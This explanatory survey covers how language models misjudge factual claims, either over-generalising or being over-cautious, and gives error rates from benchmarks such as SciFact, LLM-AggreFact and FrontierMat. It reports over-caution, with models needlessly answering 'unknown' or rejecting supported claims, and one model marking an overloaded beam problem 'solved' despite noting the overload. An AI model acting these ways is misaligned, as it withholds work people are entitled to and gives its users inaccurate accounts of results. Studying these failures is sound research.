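# Over-generalised and over-cautious reasoning when language models judge factual claims

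## What is a model asked to do when it judges a claim?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. People now give these models statements to check as well as questions to answer. A statement may come from a news story, a research proposal, a student's exam or another language model. A *claim* is a statement about the world that a model has to judge. The model's *verdict* is its decision to accept the claim, reject it or withhold judgement.

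Models misjudge claims in two opposite ways. In over-generalised reasoning, a model accepts a claim because the wording looks familiar or because a general rule seems to cover the case. In over-cautious reasoning, it answers "unknown", or even "no", although the available evidence or its own knowledge is enough to decide. Whether a verdict is either kind of error depends on what the asker wanted to know, and "is this claim right?" can mean at least four things.

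### One claim, four questions

*Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026), a study of how language models judge scientific claims, uses the example "Drinking one extra glass of water per day reduces blood pressure." One can ask a model whether this claim is true, plausible given what people already know, feasible, or supported by a particular document.

Whether drinking more water affects blood pressure is unsettled. *Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials Testing Changes in Daily Water Intake* (Hakam, Guzman Fuentes and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 trials, only a few of which reported blood pressure. In one, 20 healthy people drank an extra 30 mL per kilogram of body weight each day, roughly two litres for a 70 kg adult, and their average daytime pressure rose from 89.0 to 91.4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). In another, researchers advised 141 older men to drink an extra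 1.5 litres. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was 2.4 mmHg lower, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a rise.

*Increased fluid intake and blood pressure in healthy children* (Ardissino, Viola and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that tested a dose closer to the one in the claim. The researchers worked with ten schools in Italy and San Marino and encouraged pupils at some of them to drink more for a year. They estimated the extra intake at about 120 mL a day, perhaps half a glass. Mean blood pressure rose by 0.3 mmHg in these children and by 2.3 mmHg in the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers standardised the readings for age, sex and height, and healthy eight-year-olds are a narrow basis for a claim about people in general.

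It is easier to accept that the claim is plausible. Ardissino and colleagues suggest that drinking more water helps the kidneys to excrete sodium, or that it suppresses vasopressin, a hormone that raises blood pressure. But *The Pressor Response to the Drinking of Cold Water* found that 200 mL of room-temperature water raised blood pressure by about 10 mmHg while people were drinking it. Although this has little bearing on a habit kept up for months, someone who knew only this result would find the claim less plausible. Unlike the truth of a claim, judgements of its plausibility shift with the arguments people have just read. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), human ratings rose on average after arguments in favour and fell after arguments against.

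Unlikely claims are also different from impossible ones. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of chilling a drink. Chilling it with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense. If a model judges the snow example impossible, it rejects something that can happen.

Of the four words, "feasible" has the least settled meaning, because researchers define it differently. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with the right resources could achieve it using current science and technology. This definition suits claims about capabilities, such as a solar cell with a stated property. It suits the water claim badly, because any clinic could already run the trial, and asking whether blood pressure would then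 fall is the same as asking whether the claim is true. Mohammadi and colleagues call a claim feasible if it agrees with established knowledge and concrete experiments could support or refute it. The task in *Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) is closer to forecasting, since models judge whether a hypothesis would be confirmed using only what was available before the result. A claim can meet one of these definitions and not another, so two studies of "feasibility" may have measured different things. Feasibility also changes as technology develops, and Costello and colleagues regard it as an opinion on which experts may differ, rather than a fact.

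Mohammadi and colleagues took their example document from a trial by Nakamura, Watanabe and colleagues (2020), *Effect of Increased Daily Water Intake and Hydration on Health in Japanese Adults*. For twelve weeks, 28 people drank two extra 550 mL bottles of water a day, and their systolic blood pressure fell from 123.8 to 117.4 mmHg. The two bottles together hold four or five glasses, but the claim is about one. Blood pressure was also a secondary outcome; the primary one, fasting blood glucose, did not change. The water came from Suntory, a drinks company that employed several of the researchers. The trial supports a similar claim about a litre a day but leaves open the claim about a single glass. A judge who answers "supported" has matched the topic and the direction of the effect but overlooked the dose.

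One can therefore consistently hold that the claim is plausible, that nobody knows whether it is true, and that this trial does not establish it. A document can also support a claim that other evidence contradicts. In *Fact or Fiction*, which introduced the SciFact dataset, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) show one abstract that supports and another that refutes the claim that a pair of antiviral drugs had produced favourable responses against coronavirus. Each label is correct for its own abstract. They think an overall label of true or false would require a systematic review by a team of experts, which they did not attempt.

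### From memory or from documents

In *closed-book* judgement, the model receives only the claim and has to rely on what it retained from training. In *evidence-given* judgement, it also receives documents. Mohammadi and colleagues compared the two by presenting each claim alone, then with descriptions of the experiments in the source paper, then with the outcomes of those experiments, then with both. They kept the instruction the same throughout, so a change in the verdicts suggests that the added material caused it.

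The correct verdict may depend on whether a claim is judged against a given text or from general knowledge. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) told the people labelling claims for *FEVER*, a large dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, to answer "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. The sentence does not rule out the claim, since a person can hold two citizenships, and the labellers were to set aside their own knowledge of the world. Someone who knows Shakira's biography and has no document to go by would also be right to reject the claim.

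However, no test can exclude background knowledge entirely. In one SciFact example, the claim is about heart injury and the relevant abstract reports troponin levels. To see the connection, a judge must already know that troponin is a protein in heart muscle and that raised levels are a sign of damage. Every evidence-given test therefore allows some outside knowledge and excludes the rest, and its designers decide which knowledge to allow. As a result, "not enough information" can be over-cautious under one test's rule and correct under another's.

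### What the answer format leaves room for

Most tests use one of three formats. In the simplest, the model accepts or rejects the claim. Mohammadi and colleagues use the labels "feasible" and "infeasible", which they describe as a controlled setting for diagnosis rather than a complete model of scientific judgement. FEVER and SciFact use three labels, depending on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. The third format is a graded scale, such as SFBench's five-point scale, which runs from near-certainty that a claim is infeasible to near-certainty that it is feasible.

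The choice of answer format matters most when the judge is in doubt. Suppose a careful reader of the water trials puts the chance that the claim is true at 55 per cent. On a graded scale, the answer falls at or near the middle. With three labels, it is "not enough information". With two, it is "accept", but it would have been "reject" at 45 per cent, so a small difference in confidence produces opposite verdicts. Someone with no doubts would also answer "accept", so it is impossible to tell from the results whether an acceptance was reluctant or rash.

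Researchers sometimes remove the option to withhold judgement when they reuse a dataset. *TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for checking whether a text agrees with its source, reused FEVER but counted supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. This is defensible for that purpose, because a text that goes beyond its source is at fault whether or not the source contradicts it. But it groups the claim about Shakira with plain falsehoods, and it no longer distinguishes a model that would have withheld judgement from one that would have rejected the claim.

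Three labels are better than two, but still coarse. FEVER uses "not enough information" for claims that are too general or too specific for anything in Wikipedia to settle. It has no separate label for claims with plentiful but mixed evidence.

A model has more options when it answers in its own words. It can *hedge*, which means qualifying its verdict, as in "probably" or "at a litre a day, perhaps, but not at one glass". *Withholding*, which researchers also call abstention, means giving no verdict, as in "unknown". Neither is a fault in itself. *Correct hedging* expresses only as much doubt as the evidence and what the model has learned justify, and any doubt beyond that is over-caution.

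When a model states its confidence as a number, we can measure its *calibration*, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that turn out right. If a model gives a hundred verdicts with 70 per cent confidence, about seventy should be correct. A well-calibrated model can still be a poor judge. On a test in which half the claims are true, a model that accepted every claim with 50 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts would not help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones.

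Many models also write out intermediate steps before giving a verdict. This text is called the *reasoning trace*, and a *reasoning model* is trained to write a long trace before it answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that users rely on such traces to decide whether to trust an answer when nothing guarantees that it is correct. But a trace may discuss a trial's dose and duration at length without showing what caused the verdict.

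### Where the tasks come from, and what errors cost

The first large collections of claims came from fact-checking. For FEVER, annotators produced 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. SciFact is much smaller, with 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, mostly in biomedicine. Its claims are based on sentences in which scientists cite each other's findings, and an expert wrote negated versions to provide claims that the abstracts refute. In both datasets, the evidence already exists and the model has to read it correctly.

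Feasibility claims concern things that may not have been done yet. Much of the recent work on feasibility is sponsored by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA issued a call for proposals, *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)*, in March 2024. The programme runs for 32 months and moves from materials science to artificial intelligence and then to quantum computing. Its teams build systems that break a claim into parts and check each part. They also have to consider whether something that is possible in its parts is practical as a whole. The call describes the claim that steel keeps its structural integrity up to 400 degrees Celsius as comparatively easy to assess, and the claim that "intelligent mines" can tell soldiers from civilians as much harder.

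DARPA has funded several of the studies in this field. Costello and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, developed SFBench to evaluate the teams in the DARPA programme. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, received $3.8 million for a group led by Frank Ferraro, who wrote *Experiments or Outcomes?* with two other researchers. As a result, much of what is known about feasibility judgements concerns batteries, alloys and superconductors, and it may not carry over to medicine or politics.

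Both kinds of error have serious consequences for DARPA. Scientific American, in *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* (May 2026), describes a claim by Chinese researchers in late 2022 that existing quantum computers could in principle break encryption. A country that believes a false claim of this kind spends money and people's time on a threat that does not exist, while dismissing a real advance exposes it to the kind of surprise DARPA was created to prevent after the Soviet launch of Sputnik.

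Laboratories face a similar choice. Jansen and colleagues observe that language models can cheaply generate thousands of hypotheses, but testing them all would be costly and impractical. Within the DARPA programme, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) has developed a system called FARSCAPE that could reduce a pool of hypotheses to a number that robotic laboratories can handle. If the filter accepts a bad hypothesis, the laboratory wastes an experiment but discovers the error. The error of rejecting a good one is likely to go unnoticed, because the laboratory never tests it.

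Models also grade the answers of other models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model marks each criterion on a list as met, unmet or impossible to assess. Each claim it judges has the form "this answer meets this criterion". A lenient grader gives credit for a point the answer only seems to make, while an overly strict one refuses credit for a correct point in unfamiliar words. If a developer uses these grades to train the next model, that model can learn either habit.

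## What are the two failures, and how common is each?

A model can accept a claim, reject it or withhold judgement, and each of these is the right verdict for some claims. There are therefore nine combinations of the right verdict and the model's verdict, and six of them are errors.

| Right verdict | Model accepts | Model rejects | Model withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correct acceptance | False rejection | Needless withholding |
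| Reject | False acceptance | Correct rejection | Needless withholding |
| Withhold | False acceptance | False rejection | Correct hedging |

A model makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a claim that is false or that the evidence leaves open, and a *false rejection* when it rejects a claim that is true or still open. *Needless withholding* is when it answers "unknown" to a claim it could have decided.

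Over-generalising, as well as caution, can lead a model to reject a claim wrongly. For example, a model that reads FEVER's sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer and rejects the claim that she is Canadian has concluded more than the evidence supports.

### Right verdicts with bad reasons, and the reverse

"Over-generalised" and "over-cautious" describe how a model reached its verdict, but the table records only the verdict. An example from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, shows that a verdict does not always reveal the reasoning behind it. The claim is that water boils at 100C, and the document gives the boiling point as 212F. A small model that they trained to check claims correctly accepts this one, but its reasoning trace equates 100C with 100F. MiniCheck-7B, a larger model built for the same job, rejects the claim. Rao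 and Callison-Burch attribute the rejection to surface matching, since "100C" does not appear in the document. In other cases, surface matching makes models accept too much.

Applying a rule too broadly can have the same effect. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists common errors that models make with generalisations such as "Dogs have a tail". One is to treat the generalisation as universal and every exception as a counterexample. If David and Chuck are dogs and Chuck has no tail, it is still reasonable to infer that David has one. A model making this error would treat Chuck as a counterexample and reject the inference about David.

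*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of reasoning traces, classes correct verdicts with faulty reasoning as "lucky guesses". In a preliminary experiment reported in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a panel of models playing different roles corrected three of a single judge's verdicts. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that two of the three corrections relied on faulty arguments.

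Wrong verdicts are just as ambiguous. Rao and Callison-Burch's small model also rejected the true claim that Janet makes $18 a day at a farmers' market, because it got the arithmetic wrong despite having the figures it needed. A table of outcomes puts this rejection in the same cell as one caused by excessive doubt. Counting verdicts therefore shows how permissive or strict a model is, but finding out why requires reading and classifying its traces.

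### Surface matching and over-caution in one small verifier

Rao and Callison-Burch attempted that classification using LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of claims paired with documents, in which human labels record whether the document supports the claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote out its reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict for 30,400 examples. The researchers kept the 24,100 reasoning traces, from nine datasets, whose verdict matched the human label, and reviewed a sample of 1,000 by hand.

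Most traces involved finding a passage that stated or contradicted the claim. Far fewer involved combining information from several sentences, and hardly any involved checking a sequence of steps. The reasoning also varied a great deal between datasets. Reasoning of the form "the document does not mention this" led to fewer than 1 per cent of verdicts in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, but more than 70 per cent in FactCheck-GPT.

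None of this shows how often either failure occurs, because the filter had removed every trace with a wrong verdict. To study errors, Rao and Callison-Burch trained ClaimTrace, a model with 1 billion parameters, on the traces. They then tested it on unseen claims from LLM-AggreFact, on SciFact, and on claims made from school mathematics problems, and sorted its mistakes by type.

| Error type | What the model does | Reported frequency |
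|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap bias | Accepts a claim because it shares wording with the document | 5.3% of all general examples |
| Insufficient aggregation | Fails to combine information from several sentences | 4.6% of all general examples; 22.7% of errors in mathematics |
| Negation or temporal confusion | Mishandles a negation or a relation in time | 32.8% of errors on SciFact |
| Over-cautiousness | Demands explicit evidence for every part of a claim and otherwise rejects it | 41.4% of errors on SciFact; 25.0% of errors in mathematics |
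| Hallucinated justification | Gives confident reasons that the document does not support | Never among the two most frequent types |
| Arithmetic reasoning | Understands the problem but calculates wrongly | 43.2% of errors in mathematics |

The most common error on general claims is lexical overlap bias, the simplest form of over-generalised reasoning. The most common error on SciFact is over-cautiousness. Lexical overlap bias occurs in 5 per cent of all examples, while over-cautiousness accounts for 41 per cent of errors, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Converting between them requires the model's error rate. If ClaimTrace were wrong on a fifth of the claims in each set, lexical overlap bias would account for about a quarter of its errors on general claims, and over-cautiousness would affect about 8 per cent of all SciFact claims. The difference between the fields would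 remain, but it would be much smaller than the gap between 5 and 41 per cent.

Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of each failure. For lexical overlap, they use a claim about a football match that Swansea drew 1-1 thanks to a penalty. According to the claim, Roberto Martinez thought that the defender Seamus Coleman deserved a free kick just before he gave the penalty away. The human label is "no", but ClaimTrace accepted the claim. Their explanation is that it matched phrases without checking whether the article supported the whole statement. This is plausible, because the claim includes a manager's opinion, two refereeing decisions, a score and a stadium, and one wrong detail among so many familiar ones is easy to miss. But the researchers print the claim without the article, so a reader cannot tell which detail was wrong.

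Their example of over-caution comes from SciFact. The claim is that the 1,000 Genomes Project makes it possible to map rare genetic variants, which have larger effects on penetrance than common ones. (Penetrance is the chance that someone who carries a variant shows the associated trait.) The label is "yes", but ClaimTrace rejected the claim because the document did not mention the number of genomes.

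That is a poor reason, since the number is only part of the project's name. It is harder to say whether the verdict was also wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the document as discussing how to identify common variants and what rare ones imply. The claim also credits a particular project and compares the size of two effects. If the abstract does not name the project, a judge has to supply the connection from background knowledge, as with troponin and heart injury, and a strict judge could decline to do so. The example therefore shows over-cautious reasoning clearly but is weaker evidence of a false rejection.

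The difficulty extends to the whole over-cautious category. Rao and Callison-Burch count a rejection as over-cautious when the document supports most parts of the claim. By the usual rule, though, a document that supports only two of a claim's three parts does not support the claim. In one of the traces they print, the model applies this rule to a thermodynamics claim that mentions three laws, of which the document covers only the conservation of energy. They recommend a separate label for partial support, which would help distinguish strictness from error.

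ClaimTrace is also a very small model, compressed further to save memory, and it was trained on traces about general claims before it was given scientific ones. Its caution on SciFact may partly reflect unfamiliar vocabulary. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that a larger model might make different errors. ClaimTrace must answer yes or no and cannot withhold judgement, so all of its over-caution appears as rejection.

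### When "unknown" is one of the answers

Tests of logical reasoning often allow a third answer. In *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built HexLogicAgent, a system that runs on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. Given some premises and a statement, it has to answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

One of their examples, from Plato's *Republic*, is the statement that all acts of repaying debts are just. The premises imply that returning borrowed money is just, but that returning a weapon to an owner who has become mentally unstable is not. The correct answer is "false", because a single exception refutes a statement about all cases. A model would be over-generalising if it accepted the statement because returning money is just, or if it concluded from the weapon example that no repayment is just. It would be over-cautious if it answered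 "unknown" because the examples conflict.

The "hexagon" in the title is a scheme for keeping such statements apart. It has six positions for any class and property: all members have the property, none do, some do, some do not, the class is uniform (all or none), or it is mixed (some do and some do not). Logical relations link the positions. For instance, "all" contradicts "some do not", and "uniform" contradicts "mixed". The system locates a statement in this scheme, tries to prove both the statement and its denial, and uses the relations to resolve conflicts between the results.

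Zhang and colleagues analysed all the errors that the system made on five sets of problems. The figures below are shares of those errors.

| Right answer | System answered "true" | System answered "false" | System answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | – | 5.8% | 36.0% |
| False | 5.4% | – | 28.4% |
| Unknown | 9.0% | 15.5% | – |

In 64.4 per cent of the errors, the system answered "unknown" to a statement that the premises settled. In 24.5 per cent it judged a statement true or false when the premises left it open, and in the remaining 11.2 per cent it confused true with false. Grouped as in the first table, the errors were 64 per cent needless withholding, 21 per cent false rejection and 14 per cent false acceptance. Average accuracy across the five sets was 89 per cent, so needless withholding affected about one statement in fifteen.

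HexLogicAgent's wrong "unknown" answers do not show that language models in general withhold too much. Its rules return "unknown" when it can prove neither the statement nor its denial, and also when the two attempts conflict and the other positions do not settle the matter. The answer therefore does not distinguish a proof the system failed to find from one that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues call these errors "reasoning insufficiency", which seems a better name for many of them than caution. Their share of errors was highest, at 75 per cent, on ProverQA, a dataset with long chains of reasoning. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 82.4 to 86.5 per cent when the researchers removed the system's planning stage. They suspect that planning makes long chains even longer and lets more errors build up, which has little to do with a reluctance to commit.

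How often each failure appears also depends on the mix of problems in the test. A system can needlessly withhold an answer only when the premises prove or disprove the statement, and it can give an overconfident answer only when they do neither. A test with many more statements that the premises prove or disprove will produce more needless withholding, even if the system is equally prone to both errors.

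### Plausible findings in materials research

*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested considerably stronger models on 330 problems from materials research. Each problem describes a real study and asks what it found. The models had no tools or access to the source. In 232 problems, the model has to select every correct option from a list, so each option is in effect a separate claim that the model either endorses or leaves out.

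The most common mistake was to endorse too much. Of the five general-purpose models' wrong answers to these problems, 83 per cent included at least one finding that the study did not support. Claude Opus 5.5 selected 3.03 options on average, although only 2.33 were correct. GPT-6-Astra more often missed correct options than added wrong ones. It chose only correct options but missed some on 30 per cent of the problems, and chose all the correct options but added others on 19 per cent. The other four general-purpose models chose all the correct options but added others on between 35 and 49 per cent of the problems.

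Some of the over-endorsement is hard to defend on any reading. In one problem, the researchers withheld the grain size of a ceramic. One option was that the grains were more than 4 micrometres smaller than a stated value of 14.57, which means below 10.57. Another was that they were above 12. These cannot both be true, but GPT-6-Sol selected every option on the list.

The omissions are more instructive because they were not always clearly mistakes. In a problem about a copper composite, adding 0.3 per cent of a reinforcing material raises the strength from 276 to 367 megapascals (MPa), and the model has to judge statements about the strength at 0.5 per cent. One option says it is within 25 MPa of 367, and another says it exceeds 390. Together they cover every value above 342, so at least one had to be right unless the strength fell considerably. GPT-6-Astra chose neither, on the ground that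 "none of the proposed numerical comparisons is established". The measured value was 406. The objection is fair if the question is what the data prove, and Chen and colleagues grant that this bears on how to interpret the answer, but it is over-cautious because the problem calls for a prediction.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra were both inconsistently cautious on a problem about carbon-fibre composites. They endorsed the statement that an unreported strength was below 220 MPa, but declined to endorse the statement that it was within 10 MPa of 223.1 because this "requires the withheld i-CF tensile measurement". The first statement depends on the same measurement, which was 214.2 MPa, so both statements were true. Over-caution is more typical of GPT-6-Astra, but only on average, and here Opus 5.5 made the same error.

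FrontierMat's scoring favours leaving out uncertain options. A complete answer scores 1 point, an answer with some of the correct options and no wrong ones scores 0.5, and an answer with any wrong option scores 0. Suppose a model has judged all the other options correctly and gives the last one a probability *p* of being right. Including it scores *p* points on average. Leaving it out scores 0.5 if the option was right and 1 if it was wrong, for an average of 1 − 0.5*p*. Including it raises the expected score only if *p* is above two thirds. The prompts Chen and colleagues print ask for every correct option and do not mention this rule. A model that endorses whatever it considers more likely than not is following its instructions but loses points for doing so. Opus 5.5's overall score of 47.3 per cent, against 53.7 for GPT-6-Astra, may partly reflect this.

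Scoring cannot explain all the errors, however. Every general-purpose model failed the same 129 problems, and on 81 of these at least three models gave the same wrong answer. Unless the reference answers are wrong, the models seem to share expectations about how materials behave and to apply them even to studies that found otherwise.

### How far the leaning depends on the model, the format and the field

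The evidence is clearest for differences between models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability rather than text, on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 78.4 and 79.8 per cent respectively. But GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims and rejected 79 of the 297 supported ones, while Jev accepted 46 and rejected 54.

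*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results on a much larger part of the same collection, 29,320 claims. Two fast models of Jev's type were even more permissive, and a general-purpose frontier model was again the strictest judge tested.

| Judge | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims turned down |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Do Rosario and Atef) | 14% | 27% |
| Jev (Do Rosario and Atef) | 23% | 18% |
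| Two fast models (Hobbs and Hinson) | about 33% each | about 11% each |

The rows come from different samples. All four researchers work for AI companies, and Hobbs and Hinson tested their own system. Do Rosario and Atef told both models to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing from the document, which encourages strictness. That instruction cannot explain the difference between the two models, since Jev received it too. They differ in their *decision threshold*, which is how strong the case for a claim must seem before the judge accepts it.

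Some of the errors may come from the labels rather than the models. Both models were wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Some of these claims may be difficult, but others may have labels as debatable as the one on the 1,000 Genomes claim.

Even models from one family can differ in how often they decline to judge a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues gave two versions of the open model Qwen 3.5 300 real-world claims, with evidence collected by fact-checkers. The smaller version, with 9 billion parameters, answered "not enough information" 93 times. The larger, with 27 billion, gave that answer 151 times, and was wrong in 113 of those cases. The larger model recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, while the smaller recognised 72. When the larger model did decide, it was right slightly more often (81 per cent of the time,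 compared with 75 per cent for the smaller).

A judge that withholds verdicts too often can also give verdicts without evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims, and their judges and panels still gave verdicts on between 7 and 14 per cent of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have come from memory and been correct, so this is not a pure error rate.

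Among the newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68 per cent, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of wrong guesses, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a public set of rankings. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures this rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. These results come from models answering questions rather than judging claims.

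*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Half of the 76 designs in the main test were impossible, because the beam would collapse or the disk would burst. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 38 impossible designs and none of the 38 valid ones, so both failures are avoidable, at least where a calculation can settle the question. GPT-6-Luna wrongly flagged 18 of the valid designs. The older Claude Opus 5 flagged none of the valid designs but rejected only 10 of the impossible ones.

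Opus 5 could calculate the limits. Some of its replies noted that the load exceeded the collapse point but still marked the problem "solved". Each beam problem requires four quantities but allows only one status for all of them, and three of the four still have valid answers when the beam is overloaded. When Yang and Wang presented 80 new designs and asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 valid ones. It had accepted some of the same impossible designs when full answers were required. Either format alone would have been misleading, because the full-answer results suggest that Opus 5 tends to accept anything and the short-answer results show no errors.

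The effect of the subject area is harder to establish. Rao and Callison-Burch found very different errors on general and scientific claims, but their datasets also differ in how many claims should be accepted. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, 41 of the 45 claims from one part of LLM-AggreFact were supported, and only 7 of 45 from another. A model can therefore make few false acceptances on the first part and few false rejections on the second, whatever the subject. Yang and Wang provide a cleaner comparison, because their beam and disk problems share a format and have equal numbers of valid and impossible designs. Opus 5 rejected 1 of 20 impossible beams and 9 of 18 impossible disks, so the subject can change how often a model fails, even within one branch of engineering. The subject does not determine whether a model accepts too much or rejects too much, since Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra tended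 to make opposite errors on the same materials problems.

Neither failure has a general rate. On LLM-AggreFact, current judges accept between a seventh and a third of unsupported claims and reject between a ninth and a quarter of supported ones, and judges that make fewer errors of one kind make more of the other. These figures are specific to the models, instructions and labels used, and changing any of them could reverse which failure is more common.

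## Why does a model accept a claim on superficial grounds?

The simplest reason a model accepts a claim that the evidence does not support is that the two share wording, as in ClaimTrace's mistake about the football match. A model that looks beyond the wording may still, for example, apply a general rule too broadly or assume that a document supports whatever it does not contradict. Researchers have isolated several of these causes, often by keeping the support for a claim the same and changing something that should not affect the model's judgement.

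### From "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs"

"Ducks lay eggs" is a *generic*, a statement about a kind that does not specify how many of its members it covers. It is true even though male ducks lay no eggs. "All ducks lay eggs" is false, but *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) describes a psychology experiment in which participants accepted it about half the time. Participants who had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs still accepted it almost a fifth of the time.

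Language models make the same mistake. According to *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), Ralethe and Buys found in 2022 that early models treated generics as statements about "all". Allaway and colleagues object that the 2022 study also counted a preference for "some" as over-generalising, even though some ducks do lay eggs. They ran a stricter test that counted only "all" and still found over-generalisation. Giving the models exceptions did not entirely remove it.

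One possible reason is that models treat a generic, such as "Cats are cute", as a strict rule from the start. Given that sentence and "Chuck is a cat", one can reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, but this does not follow deductively, because Chuck may be an exception. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested 28 models, most of them from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. For inferences of this form, the models were right 81 per cent of the time when asked what one could reasonably infer, but only 25 per cent of the time when asked what followed deductively. The gap does not prove that they misread the generic, because some may have answered "yes" to everything.

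A different question is why a model accepts the generic in the first place. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked 12 models to rate generics from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). They started with two factors from research on people. *Prevalence* is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, such as how likely a duck is to lay eggs. *Cue validity* runs the other way and is how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck. An earlier study of human ratings had combined the two in a formula:

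A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is acceptability, P is prevalence from 0 to 100, and C is cue validity from −3 to +3. The last term makes cue validity matter less as the property becomes more common. One extra point of cue validity adds 1.06 to acceptability when prevalence is 10, but only 0.26 when it is 90. This is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" even though few mosquitoes do. The models' ratings followed the same pattern, though less clearly.

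Abassy and colleagues took two more factors from the models' own explanations. *Factuality* is the model's rating of whether the statement is accurate, and *overreach* is its rating of whether the statement claims more than is warranted. Factuality carried the most weight in almost every model. Overreach counted against a statement, mainly in the larger models.

To test whether these factors influence the verdict, the researchers intervened inside six small models. As a model reads, each layer of its network represents the text as a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. The researchers found the direction in which these numbers shift as rated factuality rises, then pushed the hidden state in that direction while the model judged a generic. This raised the generic's acceptability rating, while pushing along the direction for overreach lowered it. Factuality and overreach were rated on the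 same seven-point scale, so if the directions had represented only "answer with a higher number", both pushes would have raised the acceptability rating.

These models therefore have some representation of overclaiming that affects which statements they accept. But they rated only bare generics. When the researchers put "all" in front of a generic, they measured how probable the models found the rest of the sentence, not whether the models accepted it, so the study does not show when models fail to reject an overclaim. One result suggests why a model might move from a generic to an "all" claim. All 12 models rated "Ducks lay eggs" as fully accurate, while almost all of them rejected "Ducks are female", although only female ducks lay eggs. A model can correctly rate a generic as accurate without having considered how many members of the kind are exceptions.

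### Taking silence for support

When lawyers cite a case, they often add a few words in brackets to say what the court decided. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of a New York State Court of Appeals decision and one such claim about it. The models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

Of the 3,396 claims, about half contradicted the decision, a quarter agreed with it, and a quarter concerned something not in the decision. Some of this last quarter cited a relevant precedent that the court never mentioned. Others were that the court had declined to address an argument that the decision does not discuss. The language model that wrote the false claims was given the decision, so they use the right vocabulary.

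| Model | Accepted claims absent from the decision | Accepted claims the decision contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.8% | 4.4% |
| All seven | 15.4% | 4.3% |

A model can reject a contradicted claim by finding one sentence that conflicts with it. No sentence conflicts with an absent claim, so the model has to check that no passage in a long decision supports it. A model that accepts every claim unless it finds a conflict will do well on contradicted claims and badly on absent ones.

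However, the average overstates the problem because of Llama 3.3, which accepted almost half of the absent claims and recognised only 24 per cent of the invented precedents. The other six models accepted 9.9 per cent of absent claims and 4.3 per cent of contradicted ones. The two rates were almost equal for Gemini 3 Flash, but Demir and Canbaz also used that model to collect the example claims on which they based the test, which may have helped it.

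Models can also fill gaps in a source with knowledge from training. One claim described an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". That is the offence under Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a), but the court's decision cited only the section number and never described the offence. At least six of the seven models got the claim wrong. Demir and Canbaz count "supported" as an error because the models relied on knowledge of New York law from training.

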